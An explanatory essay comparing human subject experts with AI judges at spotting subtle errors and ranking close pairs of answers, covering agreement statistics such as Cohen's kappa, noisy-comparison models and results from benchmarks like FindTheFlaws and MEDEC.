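# Human experts and AI judges on subtle errors and close comparisons

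## The question and how it is measured

Language models now write long answers to questions in medicine, law, mathematics and science. Until a few years ago, people judged the quality of such answers. Now a second language model, called an AI judge, often does. It receives the question and the answer, with an instruction to grade the answer, compare it with another or look for faults in it. A subject expert is a person with professional or research-level knowledge of the topic, unlike the general annotators whom AI companies pay to rate everyday chatbot replies. Whether subject experts still judge more reliably than AI judges is an open question. The most demanding tests of this are finding a small but real mistake in an otherwise good answer and choosing between two strong answers.

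A subtle error is a flaw that changes whether an answer is right or safe but that a competent reader can easily miss. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a test set for AI judges, gives two worked answers to a problem in information theory. The task is to find the capacity, in bits, of a noisy channel whose output has an average power of at most 2, of which the noise accounts for 1. The capacity is half the base-2 logarithm of one plus the ratio of signal power to noise power. One answer uses 2 as the signal power and gets 0.7925 bits. But 2 is the power of signal and noise together, so the signal power is only 1 and the right answer is 0.5 bits. The wrong answer uses the right formula and its arithmetic after the slip is correct, so a reader who checks only the algebra will accept it. Similar errors occur in longer arguments in research mathematics. *Failure Modes of Large Language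 Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a model's proof whose only fault is one false, unsupported claim, from which the model reasons correctly.

The second job is to judge close pairs, which are two answers to the same question that differ little in quality and are usually both good. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five computer scientists about $31 an hour to compare sets of three reports on the same research question, each by a different AI system. The experts awarded gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed, and took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Several of the systems were close in quality, and the experts wanted different things from a report. For example, one put much more weight than another on whether the citations supported the claims.

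Time and money explain much of the move to AI judges. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of correct and flawed solutions with expert notes on the errors. Its clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, has nine systems answer 40 questions, which makes 1,440 pairs of reports to compare. GPT-5.5 does the scoring, and people checked 80 of the pairs. Hwang's experts produced three pairwise verdicts per sitting. At that pace, getting one opinion on every pair would take at least 360 hours of reading.

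Tan and colleagues report that AI judges rank models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal when developers train new models, and pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees one. A judge that overlooks a subtle error during training rewards the model for making it. In safety testing, missed errors have more direct consequences. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used a jury of three models to grade chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. A company that relied on such grades when deciding whether to release a product would overlook any problems the jury missed.

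### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of real errors that a judge finds. A false alarm is a sound passage or answer that the judge reports as flawed. Neither the detection rate nor the number of false alarms means much alone, since a judge that flags everything as flawed has a perfect detection rate.

The balance between them depends on how common errors are. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 contain an error, and a judge detects 90% of errors while raising a false alarm on 10% of sound answers. It will catch 18 of the 20. It will also condemn 98 good answers, so about five in six of its complaints are wrong. Test sets rarely look like this. In three of the sets that Recchia and colleagues built, half of the solutions are flawed, and a false-alarm rate that seems tolerable there could make the same judge useless in a setting where most answers are fine. (Readers who go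 to their tables should know that they count sound solutions as the positive class, so the column headed "specificity" holds the detection rate.)

In a close pair, there may be no error to detect, but the judge must still choose the better answer. Judges are prone to position bias here, meaning they tend to favor the first or second answer regardless of content. Tan's group presents each pair twice with the order swapped and marks the judge wrong if its verdict changes.

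### Raw agreement and kappa

When nobody knows the right verdict, researchers compare judges with one another. Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Expert–expert agreement is that figure for two experts working separately, and expert–judge agreement is the figure for an expert and an AI judge. It is an easy number to read and an easy one to misread. Suppose an expert and an AI judge both mark the same 100 answers:

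| | Expert says sound | Expert says flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI judge says sound** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **AI judge says flawed** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers out of 100. But two judges who handed out verdicts at random, at these same rates, would both say "sound" 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.85) and both say "flawed" 3% of the time (0.20 × 0.15). They would agree on 71% of the answers without reading any of them. Chance-corrected agreement takes this off. The commonest version, Cohen's kappa, is the part of the remaining room that the two judges actually fill:

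κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For anyone interested in errors, the kappa of 0.48 is a fairer summary of the table than the 85% raw agreement, because the AI judge agreed with the expert on only 10 of the 15 answers the expert rejected. A judge that approved all 100 answers would also reach 85% raw agreement with this expert, but its kappa would be 0.

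Kappa values are more informative than the words often used to describe them, because papers apply the same word to different ranges. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) follows a 1977 scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", whereas *AdversaBench* (2026) calls 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.

Kappa can also mislead when one label is much more common than the others. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) works through a case in which one label covers 95% of the items. Chance alone then produces 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is worse than chance. When chance agreement is this high, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply, even if two judges agree on the hard cases. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed on 90.8% of items in one dataset, with a kappa of 0.453. In a second dataset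 they agreed on only 83.7%, but their kappa was higher, at 0.491. It is therefore risky to rank kappas from test sets with different mixes of good and bad answers.

The treatment of ties also affects measured agreement. Hwang's group counted a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other did not, and a more lenient rule raises their expert–expert agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that an AI judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. That seems only partly right. Chance agreement in an even two-way choice is 50%, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because their percentage excludes every pair that the human raters called a tie, while their kappa apparently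 includes those pairs.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a panel of judges, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles graded scores and items that some judges skipped. Correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than either. In an example from Han and colleagues, a judge that marks everything 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Self-consistency, which is how often a judge agrees with itself on repeated items, is weaker still, since a judge that always prefers the first answer is perfectly self-consistent. High raw agreement does not guarantee accurate averages either. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found that some AI judges agreed with people on over 90% of answers but still gave some models total scores more than ten points off.

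### What counts as the truth

Measuring detection rates requires a list of real errors. Whatever a study treats as the truth is its reference standard, and the choice of standard limits what the study can find. If the standard is the experts' own judgments, the experts are right by definition. An AI judge would score 100% by reproducing all their judgments, mistakes included, and would lose marks for catching an error they missed. A study of this kind, however large, can therefore show that an AI judge matches experts but not that it beats them.

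Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that in much evaluation of AI responses, human judgement defines the correct label because there is nothing to check it against. This applies to many close comparisons, since it is not obvious that one of two good reports is better in any sense beyond informed readers preferring it. Where one answer is objectively better, though, preference can be a poor guide to which one it is. Tan and colleagues argue that on hard questions, people short of time tend to favour the longer or more plausible answer, which can lead them to miss subtle errors.

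To show that either side is better, a study needs a standard that does not depend on the verdicts being tested. Recchia and colleagues used several. They planted errors by asking specialists in physics, chemistry and biology to rework flawed solutions until a non-expert would probably believe them. They ran computer programs against test cases, which buggy programs fail. For medicine, they used the answer key of an existing exam. For 32 programs, two programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label, and a university lecturer in computer science decided.

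These standards have faults. A planted error may not resemble the errors that models make unprompted. Answer keys can be wrong, or correct only under one country's practice. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of two clinicians chose the keyed answer. Recchia's group could not tell whether the questions were hard, the key was wrong, or the clinicians were used to British practice and the exam was American. They left the 97 questions out of their results. This was reasonable, but it removed the questions that clinicians had most trouble with, so it probably makes the clinicians look better in the comparison.

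### Replacing one rater with a model

Without an independent standard, researchers can still ask whether a model is good enough to serve on the panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) sets out a careful version of this leave-one-out comparison. At least three people mark the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher removes one person and checks, item by item, how well that person and the model each match the remaining people. The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the removed person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. This is repeated for each person. The model passes if it wins a statistical test against at least half of them, with a small allowance in its favour because it is cheaper.

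A simpler version recomputes the agreement of the whole panel after the swap. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), replacing one expert with an AI judge slightly lowered Fleiss' kappa, from 0.658 to 0.640. Omar and colleagues propose a test that repeats the swap over many randomly redrawn panels and, by default, tolerates a rise in disagreement of at most 10%. Unlike Calderon's version, it also works when different people marked different items.

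Passing such a test shows that the model tracks what the experts have in common, but does not directly show that the model is accurate. Suppose two of three experts overlook the slip in the channel problem and the third catches it. When the third is held out, the other two both say "sound". A model that also missed the slip agrees with them perfectly, so it scores higher than the third expert, who was right.

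The same caution applies when a model agrees with experts more than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched individual experts 68% of the time on ten pairs of research reports, while the experts matched one another 58% of the time. This would mean the model is the better judge if everyone's mistakes were independent, because agreement would then depend only on how accurate each judge is. If the experts and the model share a bias toward, say, confident prose, the same figures could appear with no gain in accuracy. Omar's group can tell the two situations apart only in simulations, where they set the true labels themselves.

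Error overlap is how much more often two judges miss the same items than their separate miss rates would produce by chance. An expert who misses 30% of errors and a model that misses 20% would both miss the same 6% of errors if their failures were unrelated, so any shared misses above 6% count as overlap.

### Noticing an error and naming it

A judge can reject a bad answer for a bad reason. For example, someone who rejects the 0.7925-bit answer because of its choice of units reaches the right verdict but misses the error. Recchia and colleagues therefore score the verdict and the explanation separately. Their "match" task records whether the judge correctly calls a solution sound or flawed, and their "error-grading" task records whether the judge's account of the flaw is the same as the expert's. *FaithSieve* (2026) makes a similar distinction for proofs. Binary accuracy measures whether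 the judge correctly decides if a proof is valid, while exact accuracy requires the judge to identify the first wrong step in an invalid proof.

Naming the faulty step is a stricter test than judging whether a proof contains an error, because a random guess is right half the time on the binary verdict but only one time in ten on the faulty step in a ten-step proof. It is also a more useful skill, since an author cannot repair a flaw until someone has located it. A judge cannot rely on the final answer, because a solution can end correctly and still contain an earlier false step, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes in its instructions for marking physics solutions.

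Scoring it is messier because two competent readers may disagree about which step went wrong first, especially if an early step is misleading but literally true. Somebody must also decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error. Recchia's group gave that task to a Claude model, so their measure of AI judges itself relies on an AI judge.

### Four possible answers

For either task, experts may do better, AI judges may do better, both may do well, or both may do poorly. Agreement figures alone cannot distinguish the last two cases, because judges who miss the same errors agree as much as judges who catch them. The answer may also vary by field. In Recchia's 2025 tests, human experts did clearly better on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, while o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than individual clinicians on difficult medical questions.

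## Why agreement falls as answers get closer

Two competent experts will almost always agree that a good answer is better than a terrible one, but they may disagree nearly half the time when both answers are good, even though neither has become a worse judge. The usual explanation dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always give the same verdict. He concluded that the impression a sample makes varies from one look to the next, around a most common value.

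### A model of noisy comparison

Call the true difference in quality between two answers d. A rater does not perceive d exactly, but d plus a random error, which is as likely to favour one answer as the other. The typical size of that error (its standard deviation) is s. The rater picks the better answer whenever the perceived difference comes out above zero. If the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, the probability of this is

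p = Φ(d/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the answers are equally good, d/s is 0 and p is 0.5, a coin toss. If d is as large as s, p is 0.84, and if d is a quarter of s, p is only 0.60. (Thurstone attached an error to each answer separately. When those two errors are independent and equally large, s is 1.41 times the error for one answer.)

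Only the ratio of d to s matters. In an example from Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, the gap between specimens B and C is 50% larger than the gap between A and B, but the impressions are also 50% noisier, so 71% of judgments favour the better specimen in both cases. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make the same point about the human preferences used to train language models in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Choices alone are not enough to tell whether two answers are close or the raters are erratic. A pair is therefore close only relative to the judge's noise, and one that is close for a novice may be easy for an expert.

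Much AI work uses a very similar formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a positive strength, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. It uses a logistic curve instead of the normal curve, but the fitted results are usually very similar, so the choice doesn't affect the argument here.

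### Agreement between two raters

Now let two raters, each with probability p of picking the better answer, judge the same pair without conferring. They agree if both pick the better answer, with probability p × p, or if both pick the worse one, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the second rater has a different accuracy, q, the same reasoning gives

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

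The kappas in this table assume that the better answer comes first as often as second.

| Gap divided by noise (d/s) | One expert is right | Two experts agree | Kappa between them | An expert agrees with a flawless judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 0.84 | 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 80% |
| 0.52 | 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 60% |

In the bottom row each expert is right three times out of five, yet two such experts agree barely more often than two tossed coins. Expert–expert agreement near 50% on close pairs is what competent raters should produce, and is not in itself a reason to doubt them. AI judges show a similar pattern: in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), they agreed least when comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, two sizes of one model. Human preferences fit the model too. Khorasani and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers on which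 all annotators but one preferred the same answer, and looked at the verdict of the one left out. That annotator took the same side 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when they were stronger. (Both figures are high because the test covers only pairs on which the others were unanimous.)

The last column poses a problem for anyone testing an AI judge. A flawless judge would match an individual expert on only 60% of the closest pairs, because the expert is wrong about the other 40%. A judge that is right 80% of the time would match the expert on 56%. That is four points higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, even though it looks like failure. The gap is also hard to measure, since it would take roughly 1,200 pairs to reach two standard errors if the two percentages came from separate samples.

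Many papers treat agreement between experts as the standard a judge must meet. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares AI judges with five experts. For one of its three scores, the judge has a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined labels, while the kappa between pairs of experts ranges from 0.82 to 0.91. The paper takes such results as support for letting the judges score the whole benchmark. The comparison somewhat favors the judges, since the combined labels of five experts contain less noise than the labels of one. *Chain of Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument from 80 samples and three human annotators. This is a reasonable argument for using a judge in place of one more annotator.

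The agreement rates in *The Alien Space of Science* (58% among experts, 68% between experts and GPT-5.5) are weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is a better judge than the experts. According to the formulas, if the experts beat chance, a judge agrees with them more than they agree with each other exactly when it is right more often than they are (q > p). The paper's rates would imply that the experts were right 70% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 95% of the time. But the rates come from only ten pairs of reports, and estimating p and q uses both percentages, which leaves no data to test whether the errors were independent.

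### What more raters buy

If each expert is right 60% of the time, adding more experts improves accuracy only slowly. The majority of five such experts is right about 68% of the time, provided their errors are independent. (The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078.) That is a gain of eight points from five times as many experts, and reaching 95% takes about 65. At the pace of Hwang's computer scientists, about a quarter of an hour per verdict, 65 verdicts on one pair would take more than 16 hours of reading.

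The number is so large because random errors cancel slowly. Averaging n raters' scores leaves an error with a spread of s/√n, so the better answer gets the higher average with probability Φ(d√n/s). To hold that probability steady as d shrinks, n must grow in proportion to 1/d². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of votes needed, from about 65 to about 260. Averaging scores instead of counting votes requires about a third fewer raters, because a vote doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, but the number still grows as 1/d².

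Repeated runs of an AI judge are much cheaper, but they improve accuracy less. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each on a test of whether summaries were consistent with their source documents. A majority vote over three runs raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%. If the runs' errors had been independent, the vote would have raised it to about 89%. The other two models gained 2.3 and 2.5 points. Most of a model's errors apparently recur from run to run, so further runs will not remove them.

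### Raters who share a bias

Experts can also repeat one another's errors. Suppose the longer answer is better in exactly half of a set of close pairs, and every rater picks the longer answer 80% of the time, whatever its quality. Each rater is then right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But two of them agree 68% of the time, the same as two experts with 80% accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer will match these raters 80% of the time, just as a flawless judge would match the accurate experts.

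In the model, each rater perceives d plus a shared bias and a private error. Averaging removes only the private error, so a large panel of these raters would pick the longer answer almost every time. The Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that majorities outperform individuals, depends on independent errors, and *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that this assumption often fails in practice.

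Comparing agreement within and between two groups of raters gives a partial check on whether their errors are independent. If they are, kappa is (2p − 1)² within a group with accuracy p, (2q − 1)² within a group with accuracy q, and (2p − 1)(2q − 1) between the groups, so the between-group kappa should be the square root of the product of the other two. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot, had people and language models label the same items. The human–human kappa was 0.17, and two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Independent errors would put the kappa between people and those models near 0.32, but no human–model pair reached 0.20.

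The labels seem to have had more than two values, so the rule is only approximate here, but the shortfall is large. The models evidently share something that the people do not, perhaps a bias or a more consistent reading of the instructions. Either way, the paper warns that anyone who had checked the judge only against another model would have reported about three times the agreement that the human labels support.

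### Raters who want different things

So far, we have treated d as a single number that every rater is trying to perceive. Thurstone saw that a group may have no such number. He thought it safe to treat many judges as one only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) retells an example from his 1952 paper with Terry. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. In the pooled results, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which looks like noise. But one taster had picked the first diet in only one of ten comparisons, and the other had picked it in seven. Nearly all of the measurable effect of diet was in the tasters' disagreement. Hwang's experts, who had different views on citations, may be a similar case.

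SummEval is a set of machine-written summaries that experts and crowdworkers scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For relevance, Haldar and Hockenmaier found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 among the experts and about 0.5 among the crowdworkers. If both groups were scoring the same thing with random error, the alpha between them should be about 0.45 by the square-root check. It was 0.25, and lower still for the other three qualities. The two groups were probably scoring different things under the same name.

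*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement that comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and "signal" for disagreement that comes from the nature of the task. Adding raters reduces noise, but if raters want different things, it only gives a more precise estimate of how many people are on each side.

### Telling noise from differing standards

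The most direct way to tell whether a rater has unusual standards or is just noisy is to have them judge the same item twice. Raters with settled standards will repeat their verdicts, while noisy raters will often contradict themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models each verdict as the annotator's personal view of the right label for an item, plus an error that changes from one occasion to the next. Separating the two requires more than one verdict from each annotator on the same item.

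In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge again pairs of chatbot answers to their own earlier questions, making 75 comparisons in all. They preferred the same answer as before 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Differing standards between people cannot explain the changes, because each person's verdicts were compared only with their own earlier ones. By the agreement formula, 68% means that a single verdict matches the person's usual preference about 80% of the time. Even a judge that always picked each person's usual preference would therefore match only about 80% of their verdicts. The participants were ordinary ChatGPT users, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so experts forced to choose might be more consistent. Such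 figures are scarce, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found no data on human self-consistency in existing benchmarks for generated text.

An AI judge's disagreements with humans are easier to interpret when the human scores contain very little random error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so random human error can explain little of any large gap between their scores and an AI judge's.

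Another test is to clarify the instructions and see whether agreement rises. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political science studies and gave 13 language models the same written rules. For one study, they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, so unclear rules had caused much of the apparent noise. The coders had written the new rules themselves, which may have helped them in ways the text doesn't capture. But most of the recent language models, which had only the text, also agreed with the coders more than before. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

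Neither test exposes a bias that all raters share; detecting one requires an independent reference standard. For example, raters who favour longer answers will probably still favour them three days later, and clearer instructions will help only if they mention length.

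## Experts and models given the same flawed solutions

Comparing experts and models directly requires verdicts from both on solutions with known flaws. *FindTheFlaws*, published in March 2025, is one of the few collections that has them. Recchia and colleagues ran GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on its five datasets. For three of the datasets, they also measured how well human experts did the same job.

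### Where the flaws came from

In one dataset, Adversarial MedQA, the flaws are a model's own mistakes. An early-2024 version of GPT-4 wrote long answers to questions from US medical exams, and the researchers chose 319 questions so that it was wrong on four out of five. One question describes a woman on long-term blood thinners, with one slow clotting test and one normal one, and asks which clotting factor comes first in the pathway her drug targets. GPT-4 discussed the main types of blood thinner and picked factor X, the target of some newer drugs. A clinician objected that the slow test points to a different pathway, which starts with factor VII. Most of what GPT-4 wrote about the drugs is true, which makes the error easy to miss.

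CELS, named after contract law, evidence law, Lojban and surgery, consists of 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model argued for both answers to every two-option question, so half the arguments defend the wrong answer. At least two experts read each sentence, and only sentences on which they agreed count toward the scores.

For the other three datasets, GPT-4 inserted errors on request. In Modified TheoremQA, it corrupted expert solutions to 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science. One problem is to determine whether the rational numbers form a group under the operation a ∘ b = a + b + 3. They do, and part of the proof is that (a ∘ b) ∘ c equals a ∘ (b ∘ c), since both equal a + b + c + 6. The flawed version omits the second 3 on one side, which leads to the wrong answer that the numbers are not a group. GPQA Diamond Plus pairs correct and flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level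 science questions. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and specialists made most of them more deceptive.

Python650 contains about 650 short contest programs, half of them with a bug. The researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 missed when they asked it to check the program. One program should print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skips any height equal to the one before. If two of the top three are equally tall, it prints only two numbers.

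### Who caught more

The table gives the detection and false-alarm rates of the experts and the two strongest models.

| | Expert: caught | Expert: false alarms | o3-mini: caught | o3-mini: false alarms | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: caught | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam medicine | 44% | 8% | 78% | 0% | 79% | 5% |
| Law | 82% | 4% | 48% | 8% | 86% | 8% |
| Lojban | 87% | 1% | 90% | 33% | 92% | 30% |
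| Surgery | 90% | 9% | 85% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Programs | 98% | 1% | 98% | 3% | 93% | 19% |

On the exam questions, a single clinician's verdict was right 57.7% of the time. Four of the five models did better, from GPT-4o at 62.0% to o3-mini at 84.2%, while Llama did worse, at 45.0%. But 160 of the 222 answers were flawed, so a judge who rejected everything would have scored 72%. The clinicians and three of the models scored below that. The clinicians were too lenient, accepting more than half of the flawed answers.

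Part of this may be deference to a fluent explanation. The two clinicians who originally reviewed each question could see GPT-4's answer while choosing their own. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that GPT-4 did badly on this set. One clinician, who had answered all 319 questions, then agreed with GPT-4 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the answer key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The warning had no clear effect on the other clinicians. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with non-experts, found that people grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

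The researchers chose questions that a strong model got "wrong", which also raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and a model gets 80% of the other questions right. It will disagree with nearly all of the 50 wrong keys and with 190 of the correct ones, so about a fifth of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the key. Leaving out the 97 disputed questions should have removed most of the wrong keys, but perhaps not every question on which British and American practice differ.

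The medical baseline is also a single clinician's opinion, compared with an exam key that at least one other clinician had agreed with on every question in the test. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians together might have done better. In surgery, where the baseline is a majority vote of three, the clinicians were right on 91.1% of sentences and o3-mini on 91.2%. The surgical sentences were not chosen to make a model fail, though, so the contrast with the medical result is only suggestive. The medical result is good evidence that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat individual clinicians at marking difficult exam answers, but weak evidence about medical judgement more broadly.

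The experts outperformed the models most clearly in Lojban, with 92.3% accuracy against 83.7% for the best model. Three of the five models caught a larger share of the flawed sentences than the expert did, but they scored lower overall because they also rejected 30% to 40% of the sound ones. The expert rejected one sound sentence out of 83. Lojban has few speakers and little written text, which is probably why the models could detect errors but often failed to recognise correct statements about its grammar. The expert marked only the first 20 arguments and the models marked all 192, so the comparison is not exact.

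In law, the expert scored 89.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 89.0% and o3-mini 71.8%. These results come from only ten questions, and o3-mini's 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 85%.

In programming, the human score of 98.4% comes from marking one programmer's verdicts against the other's, which were treated as correct. o3-mini scored 97.2%, and the other models scored between 68% and 87%. Unlike the models, the programmers were told to support each verdict with test cases, which forces a reader to work through what the program does. These scores don't show whether the programmers and o3-mini missed the same bugs.

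The science and mathematics sets have no expert verdicts, but the models show the same tendency there as in Lojban. On the graduate-level science questions, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each caught 96% of the flawed solutions, but o3-mini rejected nearly 45% of the sound ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 62%.

### Saying what the error is

The second task was to describe the flaw, and a Claude model graded the descriptions. The last two rows of this table concern arguments about whether a program works.

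| Flaws correctly described | Expert | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam medicine | 34% | 66% | 54% |
| Law | 59% | 46% | 82% |
| Lojban | 87% | 71% | 62% |
| Surgery | 85% | 82% | 81% |
| Arguments with the wrong verdict | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Arguments with the right verdict | 26% | 24% | 19% |

Clinicians described 34% of the medical errors correctly, compared with 30% for GPT-4o and 5% for Llama. Recchia and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that almost all the models outperformed individual clinicians on both tasks.

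The law row needs the most caution because the grading may have contributed to the lawyer's apparent defeat. The lawyer rejected 82% of the flawed sentences, but in more than a quarter of those cases the Claude grader marked the lawyer's description as a different flaw from the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions matched the reference in almost all of its correct rejections. A bad sentence about the law can be wrong in more than one way, and a model that lists several objections is more likely to include the one in the reference. A Claude grader may also favour descriptions written in Claude's style, though this cannot fully explain the results, since o3-mini scored higher than both Claude models in medicine and Lojban.

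For the science and mathematics sets, the researchers estimated how much disagreement comes from the task itself. They gave a language model the correct and flawed solutions, labeled as such, and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched the specialists' for 74% of the science solutions and 93% of the mathematics ones. Without this help, the best models reached 65% and 75%. Some of the apparent misses in science are therefore probably disagreements over which misleading step counts as the first error, while in mathematics the models had more room to improve.

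### Right verdicts reached by faulty reasoning

The hardest task in the collection came from the arguments about programs. For each program, GPT-4 had written one argument that it worked and one that it did not. Judges did fairly well when an argument came to the wrong conclusion, which is itself a clue that there is a mistake to look for. They did very badly when the conclusion was right but the reasoning was faulty. In those cases, the programmers described the flaw correctly 26% of the time, o3-mini 24%, and the other models between 7% and 19%. After reading the failures, Recchia and colleagues concluded that both models and programmers often missed subtle errors in such arguments.

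The 26% figure probably understates programmers' ability. For most of these arguments, only one of the two programmers had found any flaw, so the researchers used that programmer's comment as the reference and scored the other programmer, who had reported nothing, against it. Some of the reported flaws were also minor, and a programmer who didn't mention them had not missed a subtle error. In the mountain example, the argument is right that the check for equal heights is at fault, but one programmer complained that it "should be more specific".

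Newer models also often miss shortcuts when they mark solutions that reach the right answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected 300 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A PhD expert labelled whether each solution derived the answer or reached it by guessing, searching or recalling a formula and checking that it fitted. The experts found such shortcuts in 35% of the solutions. A panel of AI judges, none of which marked its own work, found 61% of these. It did best in mathematics, at 76%, and worst in chemistry, at 44%. The published rates imply that it also flagged about 17% of the solutions the experts had passed.

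These figures cannot show that the experts were better, because one expert's label is the standard for each solution. A shortcut is also not always an error. One problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for those primes. A model took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But multiplying the six primes together proves the answer, because a number has only one prime factorisation. An AI judge that passed this solution would not have overlooked a mathematical mistake, and some of the panel's other "misses" may be similar disagreements about what a question is meant to test.

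### Errors inserted into clinical notes

With medical notes, there is less dispute over what the error is. For *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), annotators with medical training inserted a single error into about half of a set of exam cases and real hospital notes. One note describes a double beat at the tip of the heart and no murmur, which suggests a thickened heart muscle, but the altered diagnosis is a narrowed heart valve. Two doctors checked 569 of the 925 test notes for errors, and the models checked all of them. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-5 and eight other models on the same notes. Showing each model ten similar notes with the answers filled in improved most results.

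Both papers report accuracy and the share of errors caught for each type of error. Together, these figures imply the rates below. The doctors' rates are estimates that assume the notes they were given had the same mix of errors as the full set.

| | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | about 81% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | about 71% | about 28% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95% | 62% |
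| GPT-4.1, with examples (2025) | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-5, with examples (2025) | 95% | 48% |

GPT-5 missed far fewer errors than either doctor, but wrongly flagged almost half of the error-free notes. GPT-4.1 was about as cautious as the doctors in flagging notes and caught slightly fewer errors than the weaker doctor. In overall accuracy, the first doctor (80%) beat every model, and GPT-5 (74%) beat the second doctor (72%). The two best models were slightly better than both doctors at identifying the faulty sentence (about 70%, against 66% and 67%). The doctors agreed on whether a note contained an error in only 69% of the cases that both marked, so two doctors are too few to show how well doctors perform in general.

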